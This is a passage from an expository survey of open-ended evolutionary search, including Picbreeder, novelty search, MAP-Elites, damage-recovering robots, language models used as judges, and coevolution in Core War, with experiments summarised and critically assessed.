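Users saw 15 images at a time and chose one or more as parents. They could publish a result they liked, and anyone else could breed from it instead of starting from scratch. A detailed picture could therefore have a long ancestry bred by several users. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) analysed the ancestry of 9,758 images that users published before the site closed around 2016.

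*On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation* (Woolley and Stanley, 2011) describes the ancestry of one of the best-known images, a skull. Its ancestors looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. Users chose them for their own appeal, and nothing about them suggested a skull. The skull took 74 generations to evolve, or about 1,100 images at 15 per generation.

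Picbreeder was much worse at producing something a user already had in mind. New users who were open to anything often found an appealing image within 10 to 30 generations, usually after branching from someone else's. Those who wanted a particular thing, such as a flower or a butterfly, often found the site frustrating.

### Trying to evolve the same images again

Woolley and Stanley tested whether an automatic search could find images from Picbreeder by making each of six images the target of 20 runs. They used Picbreeder's own software and encoding but raised the population from 15 to 150 and allowed up to 30,000 generations. They scored each candidate by comparing it with the target at each of 128 × 128 points, and by comparing the differences in brightness between neighbouring points. A run succeeded if it passed a similarity threshold, which they equated to an average error of 5.75%.

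| Target | Successful runs out of 20 | Generations: Picbreeder | Generations: successful runs (average) | Connections: Picbreeder | Connections: successful runs (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 14 | 1 | 3,774 | 5 | 23.4 |
| Crescent | 11 | 12 | 3,500 | 7 | 26.4 |
| Eye | 1 | 12 | 4,840 | 16 | 24 |
| Warp | 0 | 5 | – | 12 | – |
| Butterfly | 0 | 90 | – | 75 | – |
| Skull | 0 | 74 | – | 57 | – |

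The score did work when Woolley and Stanley supplied the right network structure for the simple pattern and left only the weights to evolve. Of 20 runs, 19 succeeded, half of them within about 135 generations. Woolley and Stanley conclude that the problem was deceptive. The user who found the eye passed through several images that looked nothing like one, and a search that rewards resemblance would have discarded them. A more accurate comparison of images would have scored them even lower. The two also argue that rewarding resemblance tends to make the search fix one part of the picture at a time, and that each fix makes the network larger.

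The experiment gives good evidence that resemblance is a poor guide to these images, but the comparison with Picbreeder is less fair than it looks. Woolley and Stanley chose their targets after users had found them. Those users could have been just as pleased with countless other images, whereas the automatic search had to reproduce one particular image. Woolley and Stanley say that a person would find it virtually impossible to breed the skull again from scratch. They suggest judging Picbreeder by its steady supply of interesting images instead of by any single one. That is reasonable, but it means the success counts compare two different tasks.

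The networks may also be larger simply because they evolved for longer. NEAT adds structure as it goes, and the successful runs lasted for thousands of generations, compared with a dozen or fewer on Picbreeder for the same images. The experiment did not include equally long runs without a target, which would have shown how much the networks grow anyway. Some methods can still reach an image when it is set as an explicit target. Earle and colleagues point out that keeping a varied archive of candidates helped in later attempts, and that gradient descent reproduces the images well if it starts from a suitable network.

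### Inside the networks

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared evolved networks with networks trained by gradient descent to produce the same pictures. They took the evolved networks behind three Picbreeder images, the skull, a butterfly and an apple, and rearranged each into regular layers without changing what it computes. They then trained the same layers from random weights for 100,000 steps to reproduce each picture. The copies look virtually the same as the originals.

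Any unit's output can be drawn as a picture, so Kumar and colleagues could see how each network builds its final image. In the evolved skull network, the left and right halves match from the early layers onwards, and all the layers together contain only 24 distinct patterns. In the trained network, most units show irregular patches, and the halves do not match until the final output.

Kumar and colleagues also varied one weight at a time. In the evolved network that draws the skull, changing one weight opens and closes the mouth, and changing another makes an eye wink. In the one that draws the apple, changing a single weight swings the stem from side to side. Similar changes to the trained networks mostly smear or distort the picture. Kumar and colleagues call the trained networks' internal organisation fractured, because separate parts of the network produce what should be one feature,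 and entangled, because changing one feature disturbs others.

Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models have the same fault, which would make the models worse at generalising and at learning new things. Some of their evidence is slight. GPT-3, for instance, added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly in all three trials but failed all three with chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 no longer makes this mistake, though they note that correct answers do not show what the network is like inside.

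The main comparison is also small, covering only three images. The researchers judged the organisation of the networks by eye instead of measuring it, although they published every weight variation so that others can check. A trained network might be well organised in a way that single units don't reveal, so they also examined combinations of units and varied the weights in random directions. The trained skull network then looked slightly tidier but still much less regular than the evolved one. Networks with a more conventional type of unit gave similar results. Kumar and colleagues expect sceptics to reply that enough data will remove the problem or that internal organisation does not matter if the outputs are right, and an experiment on three images cannot settle either point.

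Another possible explanation is the layout of the networks. Gradient descent failed in all three attempts to learn the skull with the original sparse wiring, so Kumar and colleagues used layers in which every unit can connect to every unit in the next layer. The evolved network uses few of those connections, while the trained one could use them all. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) reports that gradient descent finds well-organised solutions only within a narrow range of depths and connection densities. If that is right, the wiring accounts for at least part of the difference.

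The training objective matters too. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained a second network to compress and reconstruct the first network's internal activity, and penalised the first when its activity was hard to reconstruct. With this penalty, gradient descent produced visibly more regular patterns for the Picbreeder images. The penalty also helped a small language-model-style network learn the general rule for division in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as on a clock, in about a twelfth of the usual training steps. Stanley and Lehman worked on both this study and the 2025 one. The new results weaken the earlier suggestion that only an open-ended search like Picbreeder's can produce such networks.

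Better organisation seems to have practical benefits, at least for these pictures. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, repeatedly trained the networks to change one region of an image and then change it back, and measured the damage elsewhere. When trained to open the skull's mouth, the evolved network kept the rest of the face intact for 30 cycles, while the face in the conventionally trained network gradually deteriorated. The evolved networks also forgot less when altering the butterfly and the apple. This advantage disappeared when the change was an X painted on one side of the skull, which does not fit the way the network divides up the image.

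Lehman and Stanley produced most of the changes by varying the evolved networks' own weights, which favoured those networks. They therefore used an image-editing model to make two new versions of the skull. The evolved network forgot less on both, though not all the edits they tried worked equally well. Adding spare units to the evolved networks made them forget more, so compactness, however it arises, may be part of their advantage.

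### Teaching a program to judge

Picbreeder needed many users for several years to collect its images, which is more help than most projects can get. The alternative is to use people's time to build an automatic judge, for example by asking experts for their rules. Parmee describes a genetic algorithm that varied the shape of cooling holes in gas turbine blades to find designs that needed little coolant. A second program then rated the best designs for ease of manufacture and choice of materials, using rules of thumb from Rolls-Royce engineers. This approach requires experts who can put their judgement into words.

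When people cannot judge every candidate, a model called a surrogate can learn to predict their ratings or choices, as in the soup example. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues trained such a model on only about 900 choices between pairs of short video clips, and used its scores to train a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. They used reinforcement learning instead of evolution. The model could score every attempt, which would have been too many for a person to watch.

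A surrogate is most reliable for candidates that resemble the ones people rated. Selection soon moves the population away from these candidates, so people have to keep rating new ones.

Large language models, which Hughes and colleagues proposed as judges, often need no ratings for the task. In *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (2023), Herbie Bradley and colleagues used them to evolve short stories, poems and opinion pieces. In their method, QDAIF, a language model writes a new text after seeing earlier ones. The program then asks a language model whether the text is good and uses the probability it gives to "yes" as the score. It uses another question to place the text on a scale, such as from horror to romance, and keeps the best text for each part of the scale. People who rated the results agreed reasonably well with the model.

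OMNI, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced in the same year, chooses tasks for a learning agent to practise. It uses a language model to judge how interesting the tasks are, rather than their quality. A program can measure whether the agent is improving at a task, but an agent can keep improving at trivial variations, such as collecting three pieces of wood instead of two. OMNI therefore prompts the language model with a list of what the agent can already do, to identify new tasks that would be interesting. In simple game worlds, agents trained this way learned more than agents whose tasks were chosen at random or by their progress alone. A later version, OMNI-EPIC, also uses the language model to write the code for new tasks. These systems use a model to make the judgement that Clune expected people to make.

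### How selection amplifies a judge's errors

A small bias matters much more in evolution than in a single decision. Suppose a judge slightly prefers busy images, so that these leave 10% more copies per generation than equally good plain ones. If the two kinds start equally common, busy images outnumber plain ones by nearly 7 to 1 after 20 generations and by more than 13,000 to 1 after 100. Random errors do less harm because they favour different candidates each time and tend to cancel out.

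In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Lianmin Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people about which of two chatbot answers was better more than 80% of the time, roughly as often as people agreed with each other. However, its verdict could depend on which answer came first, and language-model judges tended to favour longer answers. Shuffling the order turns the first bias into random noise. The bias towards length always pushes in the same direction, so a population of texts selected by such a judge would probably keep getting longer, even though the judge agrees with people on most pairs.

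To test how a model's choices affect a whole archive, Earle and colleagues rebuilt Picbreeder and replaced its users with a vision-language model, usually Gemini 2.5 Pro. In each session the model either branched from a published image or started afresh, chose parents from 15 images for 20 generations, and published one result with a title. It also rated images in the archive from 1 to 5. Each run had 2,000 sessions, and the researchers repeated every experiment six times.

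The model found images of recognisable things, including a car, but it repeatedly branched from the same few images, and some of its archives contained dozens of minor variations on a fox or a fishbone. On a measure of visual variety, the model's archives scored 0.614, compared with 0.681 for the human archive and 0.612 for random choices. Human users also have favourites, but their tastes differ, so no one user's favourites dominate the site.

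Changing the model's memory produced other fixations. Without memory of its previous choice, it often published duplicates. With a memory of ten steps, it produced many nearly photographic images of soda cans seen from above, which rarely appeared at other settings. Replacing a quarter of its parent choices with random actions raised visual variety to 0.638, but the images became less sharp.

Earle and colleagues also tried to imitate a crowd by giving the model different personalities. With ten personalities, visual variety did not improve. One, instructed to look for the dry red of terracotta, filled part of the archive with almost identical red squares. With 1,000 personalities, visual variety rose to 0.665, and variety of meaning reached 0.734, slightly above the human archive's 0.730. The researchers measured variety of meaning by having Gemini describe each image and comparing the descriptions.

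But between 10% and 20% of the images in archives with many personalities were dense, mostly grey patterns that people could not interpret. Earle and colleagues suspect that these images resemble the ones researchers build deliberately to fool image-recognition systems, and that the model may describe the same pattern in many different ways. If that is right, some of the measured variety came from the describing model's mistakes. (How candidates come to exploit a judge is a subject of its own.)

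The newer Gemini 3 Pro was a worse judge than Gemini 2.5 Pro and concentrated more on perfecting particular forms, while two smaller Qwen models filled their archives with visual noise. Earle and colleagues recommend asking people to judge the archives, which would test both the models' judgement and the automatic measures of variety.

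## Selection for novelty and variety

Even a perfectly accurate evaluator can mislead the search. Suppose a robot has to find its way out of a maze, and its fitness function measures how close to the exit it stops. The maze is deceptive because one corridor comes within two metres of the exit and then ends in a wall, while the route out starts by leading away from it. Robots that drive into the dead end soon outscore the others and fill the population. To get out, their descendants would first have to stop further from the exit, but selection removes any that do.

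Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, use "deceptive" more broadly, for any problem that a reasonable evolutionary algorithm fails to solve in a reasonable time. The maze is deceptive under either definition. Lehman and Stanley also argue that most ambitious goals are deceptive, but their definition makes this claim a little too easy to defend, since it covers any problem that is too hard for the algorithm, even if the score doesn't lead the search away from the goal.

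### Novelty search

*Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty* (Lehman and Stanley, 2008) introduced novelty search, which favours parents whose behaviour differs from what the search has already found. The designer chooses a behaviour descriptor, a list of measurements the program uses to compare candidates. For the maze, Lehman and Stanley used the coordinates where the robot stops, so two robots that stop at the same point count as the same even if they took different routes.

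The novelty of a candidate x is

ρ(x) = (1/k) · Σ dist(x, μᵢ), summed over its k nearest neighbours.

Here μᵢ is the i-th nearest neighbour, dist is the difference between two descriptors, and the designer sets k by experiment. The program looks for neighbours in the current population and in an archive, a permanent record of behaviours that were novel enough when they first appeared. Without an archive, the population could move back and forth between parts of the maze and score highly each time for returning to places it had already visited.

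Suppose k = 3 and earlier robots stopped at (9, 5), (9, 6) and (10, 5), all in the dead end, and at (2, 2), near the start. The exit is at (12, 6). A new robot, A, stops at (10, 6) in the dead end. Its three nearest neighbours are 1, 1 and 1.41 away, so its novelty is 1.14. Robot B stops at (5, 2), where its nearest neighbours are 3, 5 and 5.66 away, so its novelty is 4.55. Novelty search favours B, whereas selection by distance to the exit would favour A, which is 2 away from the exit while B is about 8 away. The reward for visiting B's part of the maze shrinks as more robots stop there. If B enters the archive, a later robot that stops at (5, 3) scores 2.88 instead of 4.21.

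The rest of the evolutionary algorithm stays the same. The program still checks whether each robot has reached the exit so that it can stop when one does, but this check does not affect which robots reproduce.

Novelty search does not need to try every possible neural network, because a vast number of different networks make a robot stop in the same place. There are therefore far fewer behaviours than genotypes, and a repeated behaviour gets a low novelty score. Once the robots have hit every wall within easy reach, they can only do something new by steering around one. Lehman and Stanley also used NEAT, which starts with small networks and adds to them, so simple behaviours tend to come before complicated ones.

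### Mazes and walking robots

In their main experiments, Lehman and Stanley used NEAT to evolve a network that steered a simulated robot through a maze. The robot had six sensors for nearby walls and four for the direction of the exit. They ran the same program with three selection rules on two mazes, 40 times each, with up to 250,000 evaluations per run. A robot that stopped within five units of the exit counted as a solution.

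| Selection rule | Medium maze: successful runs | Medium maze: average evaluations | Hard maze: successful runs | Hard maze: average evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 40 | 18,274 | 39 | 35,109 |
| Closeness to the exit | 40 | 56,334 | 3 | – |
| Random | 21 | – | 4 | – |

On the hard maze, selecting for the goal was no better than choosing parents at random. Since only the selection rule differed, the score must have caused the failure. Novelty search also found smaller networks for the medium maze, with about 25 connections on average compared with 67 for selection by goal.

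A maze with a dead end near the exit is an ideal case for novelty search, so Lehman and Stanley also tried a harder task, in which a simulated two-legged robot had 15 seconds to walk as far as possible. The only input to its network was whether each foot was touching the ground. The goal-driven version rewarded distance. For novelty search, the descriptor was the robot's position at every second, so a new way of falling over could score as highly as a good walk. Over 50 runs of each method, Lehman and Stanley report that the best walkers covered an average of 4.04 metres with novelty search and 2.88 metres with goal-driven search. The longest walks were 13.7 and 6.8 metres, respectively. More than 40% of the goal-driven runs ended with robots that took fewer than four steps, presumably because lunging forward gains distance immediately, while early attempts at a rhythmic gait usually end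 in a fall.

### MAP-Elites

Novelty search gives little reward for improving a behaviour it has already found. Once it has found a slow, clumsy walk, a better version of the same walk scores almost nothing. If selection rewarded speed across the whole population, the fastest kind of walker would displace the others. Lehman and Stanley therefore combined novelty with local competition, in which each candidate competes on performance with its 15 nearest neighbours in behaviour.

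MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, describe in detail, uses a simpler arrangement. The designer chooses a performance score and a few features in which the candidates should vary. For robot designs, the score could be speed and the features could be height and weight. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. It divides each feature into ranges, which produces a grid. One cell might hold robots between 20 and 30 centimetres tall that weigh between one and two kilograms.
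2. It creates some random candidates, tests them and puts each in the cell that matches its features. If several belong in the same cell, it keeps the best.
3. It picks an occupied cell at random, with equal odds for every cell, and makes a mutated copy of the candidate there.
4. It tests the copy and records both its score and its features.
5. It puts the copy in the matching cell if that cell is empty or its occupant scores lower, and otherwise discards the copy.
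6. It repeats steps 3 to 5 until time runs out.

The child of a tall, heavy robot may be short and light. If it is the fastest short, light robot so far, it gets that cell, even if it is much slower than its parent. The parent keeps its own cell. The result is a map of the best candidate of each kind. Researchers call such methods quality diversity or illumination algorithms.

A map is useful to someone who cannot decide how much one feature should count. Mouret and Clune describe earlier attempts to evolve soft robots, in which the search rarely used a stiff, bone-like material the researchers wanted to see. They could have added a reward for bone, but too large a reward would have filled the robots with it, and nobody knew the right amount. With bone content as a feature, MAP-Elites looks for the best robot at each level of bone, and the researchers can choose afterwards. Coolblue could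 likewise have kept the most accurate forecast for each balance of surplus and shortage instead of fixing a penalty before the search.

Mouret and Clune compared MAP-Elites with goal-driven evolution, novelty search with local competition and random sampling on a small pattern-recognition task for neural networks, with 20 runs of each. MAP-Elites filled more of the grid than the others did, and with better networks. It also found the best single network, although only the goal-driven algorithm was designed for that. But the task is deceptive and the goal-driven algorithm had nothing to keep its population varied, so it was easy to beat. Mouret and Clune also describe their data as preliminary.

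They also traced the ancestry of a few of the final networks. Most parents came from nearby cells, but over many generations the lineages often passed through distant parts of the grid. A separate search for each cell would have missed these routes. In *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation* (2018), Mouret suggests that the best candidates of different kinds tend to have similar genotypes, and proposes using this similarity to reduce the large number of evaluations MAP-Elites needs.

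### A robot that recovers from damage

Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *Robots that can adapt like animals*, used such a map to help a six-legged robot walk after it was damaged. The map gave the robot a large collection of different gaits to try, whereas engineers usually try to foresee each type of damage and prepare a response to it.

A gait was a list of 36 numbers, each with 21 possible values, which allowed about 4 × 10⁴⁷ gaits. The descriptor was the share of time that each of the six legs spent on the ground, rounded to one of five values, so the grid had 5⁶ = 15,625 cells. The score was how far the robot walked in five seconds. MAP-Elites tested 40 million gaits on a simulated, undamaged robot and filled roughly 13,000 cells, which took about two weeks on a 16-core computer.

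When the real robot slows down, it tries the gait with the highest predicted speed and measures the result. If the map predicts 0.30 metres per second and the robot reaches only 0.05, the program lowers its prediction for that gait by almost the whole difference and for similar gaits by less. The predicted speed of gait x is μ(x) = P(x) + c(x), where P(x) is its speed in simulation and c(x) is a correction based mainly on tests of similar gaits. The robot next tries the gait with the largest μ(x) + κσ(x), where σ(x) is the uncertainty of the prediction and κ sets how much weight that uncertainty gets. It stops when a tested gait reaches 90% of the highest speed currently predicted for any gait in the map.

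Cully and colleagues built eight maps and used each one five times in each of six conditions, for a total of 240 trials on the real robot. They compared the results with a standard hand-designed gait that moves three legs at a time. The speeds for the adapted gaits are medians.

| Condition | Adapted gait (m/s) | Standard gait (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.24 | 0.04 |
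| One leg without power | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| One leg missing | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Two legs missing | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.30 | 0.12 |

In the four conditions with unrepaired damage, the robot typically needed eight attempts and 66 seconds to adapt. The standard gait could not adapt, so beating it shows only that the robot recovered. A comparison with other learning methods on a simulated robot missing one leg is more informative. After 17 attempts, the full method reached 0.26 metres per second. Picking gaits from the map at random and keeping the best reached 0.21, while a standard learning method that searched all 36 numbers directly reached 0.04. Most of the advantage over direct search therefore came from the map. The direct search did not have the benefit of the map's 40 million simulated trials, but this matters little in practice because those trials are run before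 the robot is damaged.

The designers specified that the robot should walk fast and that its gaits should differ in how they use the legs. They did not need to know which injuries would occur or which gait would suit each one. Varying leg use happens to suit the loss of a leg, because the map is bound to include gaits that hardly use that leg.

### Variety in language-model search

Systems that evolve programs or texts with language models also use grids of this kind. QDAIF, which evolves stories and poems, is a version of MAP-Elites. *Contrastive Concept-Tree Search for LLM-Assisted Algorithm Discovery* (Leleu, Gunathilaka and colleagues, 2026) lists AlphaEvolve among the systems that maintain variety with an archive like that of MAP-Elites.

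It is hard to know beforehand which features of a program should form the grid. Leleu and colleagues let the language model decide. After each new program, the model lists the ideas the program uses, and the system arranges them in a tree from general to specific. It then divides the archive into better and worse programs and gives each possible parent the weight

w(b) = p⁺(b) / p⁻(b),

where b is the parent's set of ideas, and p⁺(b) and p⁻(b) are the estimated probabilities of finding that set among the better and worse programs. A set that is three times as probable among the better programs gets a weight of 3.

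On several mathematical problems, including circle packing, this approach found better programs in the same number of attempts than three simpler rules, which chose the best program, one of the top five, or any program at random. Leleu and colleagues attribute most of the gain to learning which ideas to avoid. The system sometimes tries rare ideas, but it mainly uses its descriptor to pursue a higher score. The result is therefore evidence that a language model can write a useful descriptor, but it provides little evidence about selection for variety. The designer no longer has to choose the features, but the model's sense of which ideas matter comes from its training.

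### What the behaviour descriptor specifies

Lehman and Stanley present novelty search as search without an objective. They answer the objection that novelty is itself an objective by arguing that an objective describes where the search should go, whereas novelty depends on where it has already been and keeps changing. This is a fair reply for novelty search, which has a selection rule but no destination, but it does not work for MAP-Elites, which needs a performance score for every candidate.

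A more serious objection is that the descriptor contains the designer's knowledge of the solution. In a maze, the descriptor records where the robot stops, so a search that keeps spreading robots over new stopping points is likely to get one to the exit. If the designer had recorded the number of turns instead, the search would have rewarded robots for spinning on the spot. Lehman and Stanley accept that the measure has to suit the problem and that choosing it biases the search.

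They tested how much the choice of descriptor matters on the hard maze. They laid a grid over the maze and treated all robots that stopped in the same square as identical. Even a 4 by 4 grid, which distinguishes only 16 behaviours, led to a solution after about 117,000 evaluations on average, roughly three times as many as with exact positions. Most finer grids did about as well as exact positions. But when the descriptor was the distance to the exit, only 11 of 40 runs succeeded. With that descriptor, a robot in the dead end counts as identical to one that stops equally far from the exit on the correct route, so finding that route earns little reward. A descriptor can therefore be crude as long as it separates the behaviours that lead to a solution from those that do not, but the designer has to judge which are which.

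The walking robot seems to be only weak evidence against this objection. When Cully and colleagues repeated their simulations with six measurements drawn at random from a list of 63, the robot recovered about as well, which suggests that a designer needs little insight into which measurements matter. But the researchers had chosen all 63 with a walking robot in mind. The list includes the forces on the legs, the tilt of the body and the energy each leg uses, and almost any six of its measurements will distinguish different ways of walking.

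The descriptor did limit the results in another experiment, in which a robotic arm with eight joints had to drop a ball into a bin. The descriptor was the final position of the arm's gripper. Cully and colleagues damaged the arm in 14 ways. It succeeded in every run for 12 of them, but in only 60% and 80% of runs for the other two. In those two cases, the arm needed postures that were missing from the map. The researchers believe this was mainly because the descriptor left out important differences between postures.

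Choosing a descriptor is still often easier than stating a goal. A cook who cannot define a good soup may know that saltiness and thickness matter, and she can make soups across the range of both and taste them. But if the best soup depends on a herb she never thought of varying, she will not find that soup by filling the grid, and she cannot tell from a well-filled grid that it is missing.

### Too many ways to be new

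Mouret and Clune write that novelty search does not work well when the space of behaviours is very large. However, Lehman and Stanley found that it still solved the hard maze consistently when they recorded the robot's position at 200 moments instead of one, which made the behaviour descriptor 400 numbers long. The number of evaluations did not increase significantly.

Removing two of the outer walls did far more harm. A robot could then drive out into empty space and stop somewhere new every time without learning anything about the maze. Novelty search succeeded in 5 of 100 runs and goal-driven search in 2 of 100. The success of novelty search therefore depends less on the number of measurements than on how many useless behaviours are both new and easy to produce. The walls of the closed maze ruled out most of these behaviours, but other problems have no such limits. For example, a program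 can label 1,000 photographs as cats or dogs in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ different ways, and nearly all of them are new and wrong.

Lehman and Stanley suggest restricting which behaviours can count as novel. For example, the selection rule could give no credit for novelty to robots that leave the open maze. This puts part of the goal back into the rule, but a requirement to stay inside is much easier to write than directions to the exit.

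In MAP-Elites, every added feature multiplies the number of cells. Six features with five values each give 15,625 cells, and twelve would give about 244 million. The designer therefore has to choose a few features, or use larger cells, before knowing which features are important.

### Improving the goal measure

If the goal measure causes the deception, a better one might remove it. In the maze, the length of the route to the exit would be a better score, but measuring it requires already knowing the way. Designers of walking robots often have more general knowledge. They can require left and right legs to move symmetrically, impose a rhythm or start with an easier version of the task. Lehman and Stanley deliberately left all such help out of their walking experiment, so it compares novelty search with the plainest form of goal-driven search.

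*Measuring NEAT Performance on a Variably Deceptive Bipedal Walking Task*, a student's course paper, describes an attempt to test this by varying how deceptive a walking task is. Goal-driven NEAT beat novelty search by a wide margin in every experiment, and by some measures it did better as the deception decreased. The student calls the results not entirely consistent and possibly inconclusive, so they are weak evidence that a better goal measure is enough. But they suggest that the advantage Lehman and Stanley found for novelty search in walking may depend on the details of the task.

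Lehman and Stanley answer that refining the measure works only when somebody understands the steps towards the goal, and that nobody does when the goal is ambitious. They also cite the no-free-lunch theorems as proof that no method can overcome deception in general. The theorems apply equally to novelty search when it is used to reach a fixed exit, so they do not favour either side.

Lehman and Stanley found limits to both approaches when they tested them on harder problems. They generated 360 random mazes whose shortest routes ranged from 10 to 100 steps, and evolved small programs that could turn, move forward and check for a wall or the exit ahead. They ran novelty search, goal-driven selection and random selection ten times each on every maze. Novelty search solved significantly more mazes than the other two, and gained more from extra generations. But its success rate also fell as the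 routes got longer, and none of the three methods could reliably solve more than a few of the mazes with routes of over 80 steps. They take this as tentative support for the view that, beyond a certain difficulty, trying to reach one particular goal from a random start may be futile whatever the selection rule.

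## Selection by opponents, changing environments and survival

A novelty score changes as the archive fills, but the maze stays the same. In coevolution, a candidate's success depends on other candidates or tests that are also evolving, so the standard it has to meet can rise during the run. For example, a chess program that plays against its own relatives needs no examples of good moves, because the rules of chess determine who wins. Winning becomes harder if its opponents improve.

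### Evolving opponents

In 1990 Danny Hillis used coevolution to design sorting networks. A sorting network is a fixed sequence of comparisons, each of which swaps the numbers at two positions in a list if they are in the wrong order. Hillis wanted to sort any 16 numbers with as few comparisons as possible, and the best known network used 60. A network that sorts every list of 16 zeros and ones will sort any 16 numbers, so a complete test takes 2¹⁶ = 65,536 lists. Running all of them on every candidate would have been slow, so Hillis used small samples instead.

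With random samples of lists, the networks soon sorted nearly every list they received, and the best network had 65 comparisons. Hillis then let the samples evolve too. Each sample was a group of 10 to 20 lists, and it scored well if the network it faced failed to sort them. The samples therefore shifted towards lists that the current networks got wrong, and the best network now had 61 comparisons. The goal was still fully written down, and coevolution only chose the tests. Hillis also gave all the starting networks the same first 32 comparisons, which most of the best known networks share.

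In 1994, Karl Sims used coevolution to evolve simulated creatures made of blocks. Each creature's genotype described both its body and the neural circuits that moved it. Two creatures started on opposite sides of a cube and competed to control it. If a creature finished at distance d from the cube and its opponent at distance e, its score was 1 + (e − d)/(e + d). A creature one metre away whose opponent was three metres away scored 1.5, and the opponent scored 0.5. Some creatures evolved arms that pulled the cube in, while others blocked or pushed their opponents.

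Sims still had to design the contest, though he did not have to think of these strategies. A tall creature could have won by falling onto the cube, so he made taller creatures start further back.

### How coevolution goes wrong

A candidate that beats its current opponents is not necessarily better than its ancestors. Suppose a population plays rock, paper, scissors. Each strategy's score is the share of the population it beats minus the share that beats it, and its own share is multiplied by 1 plus that score in each generation. If 60% play rock, 10% paper and 30% scissors, rock scores 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20, so its share grows to 60% × 1.20 = 72%. Repeating the calculation gives these shares:

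| Generation | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| 1 | 72% | 13% | 15% |
| 3 | 63% | 34% | 3% |
| 5 | 21% | 77% | 2% |
| 8 | 0.09% | 87% | 13% |
| 11 | 0.01% | 33% | 67% |

Paper replaces rock as the most common strategy, and scissors then replaces paper. Each new leader beats the previous one, but the population has not improved, because every strategy still beats one of the other two and loses to the other. A strategy can also die out. With 1,000 players, a share of 0.01% is a tenth of a player, so rock has probably disappeared by generation 11. Scissors then takes over completely, although a single rock player would beat everyone, and rock can return only through mutation.

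Coevolution can also stop because the contest becomes one-sided. A beginner who loses every game to a grandmaster cannot tell from the results which of her openings was better. If Hillis's test lists had become so hard that every network failed all of them, the scores would all have been zero, and selection would have had no differences to act on, as with the bicycle lock.

A common remedy for cycling is to keep past champions and make new candidates play them too, so that a strategy cannot win just by exploiting the weaknesses of current opponents. Another is to divide the credit for beating an opponent among all the candidates that beat it. If ten candidates beat opponent A, each gets a tenth of a point, while the only one that beats opponent B gets a full point. This helps a candidate with a rare skill survive even if it loses most of its games.

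For one-sided contests, John Cartlidge and Seth Bullock proposed rewarding opponents or tests for winning often but not too often. The reward is 2x/v − x²/v², where x is a test's success divided by that of the most successful test. With v = 0.75, the reward is highest for a test that does three quarters as well as the most successful one. This favors tests that leave the candidates some chance of winning.

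None of these remedies shows whether a run is making progress. To check this, researchers can play current champions against their ancestors or against a fixed group of opponents that plays no part in selection.

### Language models that write competing programs

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) uses both past champions and outside opponents. Its programs, called warriors, fight in Core War, a game from 1984 in which they share a circular memory, typically of 8,000 cells. A simulator runs the warriors' instructions in turn. A warrior can overwrite any cell, including its opponent's code, and a process stops if it reaches a particular instruction. Some warriors scatter this instruction through the memory, some search for an enemy before they attack, and others survive by making many copies of themselves.

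At each time step, the warriors still running split a fixed amount of credit equally. In a fight between two warriors, the total credit is 2. If one stops halfway through, it gets 0.5 and the survivor gets 1.5. The language model GPT-4.1 mini writes the first warriors and mutates them. MAP-Elites then keeps the best warrior in each cell of a grid defined by memory use and number of parallel processes. Replacing the grid with a single cell made the search perform worse.

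The first experiment ran a separate search against each of 294 warriors written by people. Together, the evolved warriors beat or tied with 96.3% of the human-written ones, but the average evolved warrior beat or tied with only 27.9%, because each search had mostly found a way to beat its own opponent. Without evolution, a warrior written by the language model beat 1.7% on average.

In the next experiment, each search ran for several rounds. The winner of each round became an opponent in later rounds, and the researchers varied how many past winners a new warrior had to face. They measured progress against 317 human warriors that the search had not used. On average, the evolved warriors beat or tied more of these as the rounds went on, even when the only opponent in each round was the previous round's winner. The search had also run for longer by the later rounds, which may explain part of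 the rise.

Raising the number of past champions from one to ten reduced three-way cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, by 77%, which supports the usual remedy. But as opponents accumulate, each new one affects the score less, so the demands on a new warrior also change less. There is therefore a trade-off between stability and a constantly changing challenge. Separate runs also drifted towards warriors that performed similarly against human-written warriors, although their code remained different. Kumar and colleagues describe this trend as weak and visible only across many runs.

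### Evolving the objective function

In Core War the rules still define a win. Sipper, Moore and Urbanowicz (2019), in *Solution and Fitness Evolution (SAFE)*, tried to evolve the scoring rule itself. They used two mazes in which selecting for closeness to the exit leads robots into dead ends. One population held robot controllers, each a list of 16 numbers. The other held objective functions, each a pair of weights between 0 and 1. An objective function with weights a and b gives a robot the score

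a × (1/distance to the exit) + b × novelty.

Every objective function scores every robot, and only each robot's highest score counts. The researchers also had to select among the objective functions. They first rewarded those whose scores agreed with the robots' distance to the exit, but this brought back the dead ends. In the version that worked, they selected objective functions only for having unusual weights, whether or not these helped the robots.

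The table shows how many of 500 runs found a way through each maze.

| Selection rule | First maze | Second maze |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the exit | 0 | 0 |
| Novelty | 322 | 10 |
| SAFE | 328 | 17 |
| SAFE's formula with both weights fixed at 0.5 | 307 | 17 |
| Random search | 9 | 0 |

Evolving the weights instead of fixing them made little difference. Judging by the formula, this may be because each robot keeps its highest score, so functions with large weights decide nearly all the scores. The closeness term is also below 0.5 until the robot comes within two cells of the exit, whereas novelty is a distance that can be many cells, so novelty probably dominated unless the program rescaled these values. The experiment shows that combining a goal with novelty can work, but it is weak evidence that a program can discover what to measure, because the researchers chose both measurements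 and knew where the exit was.

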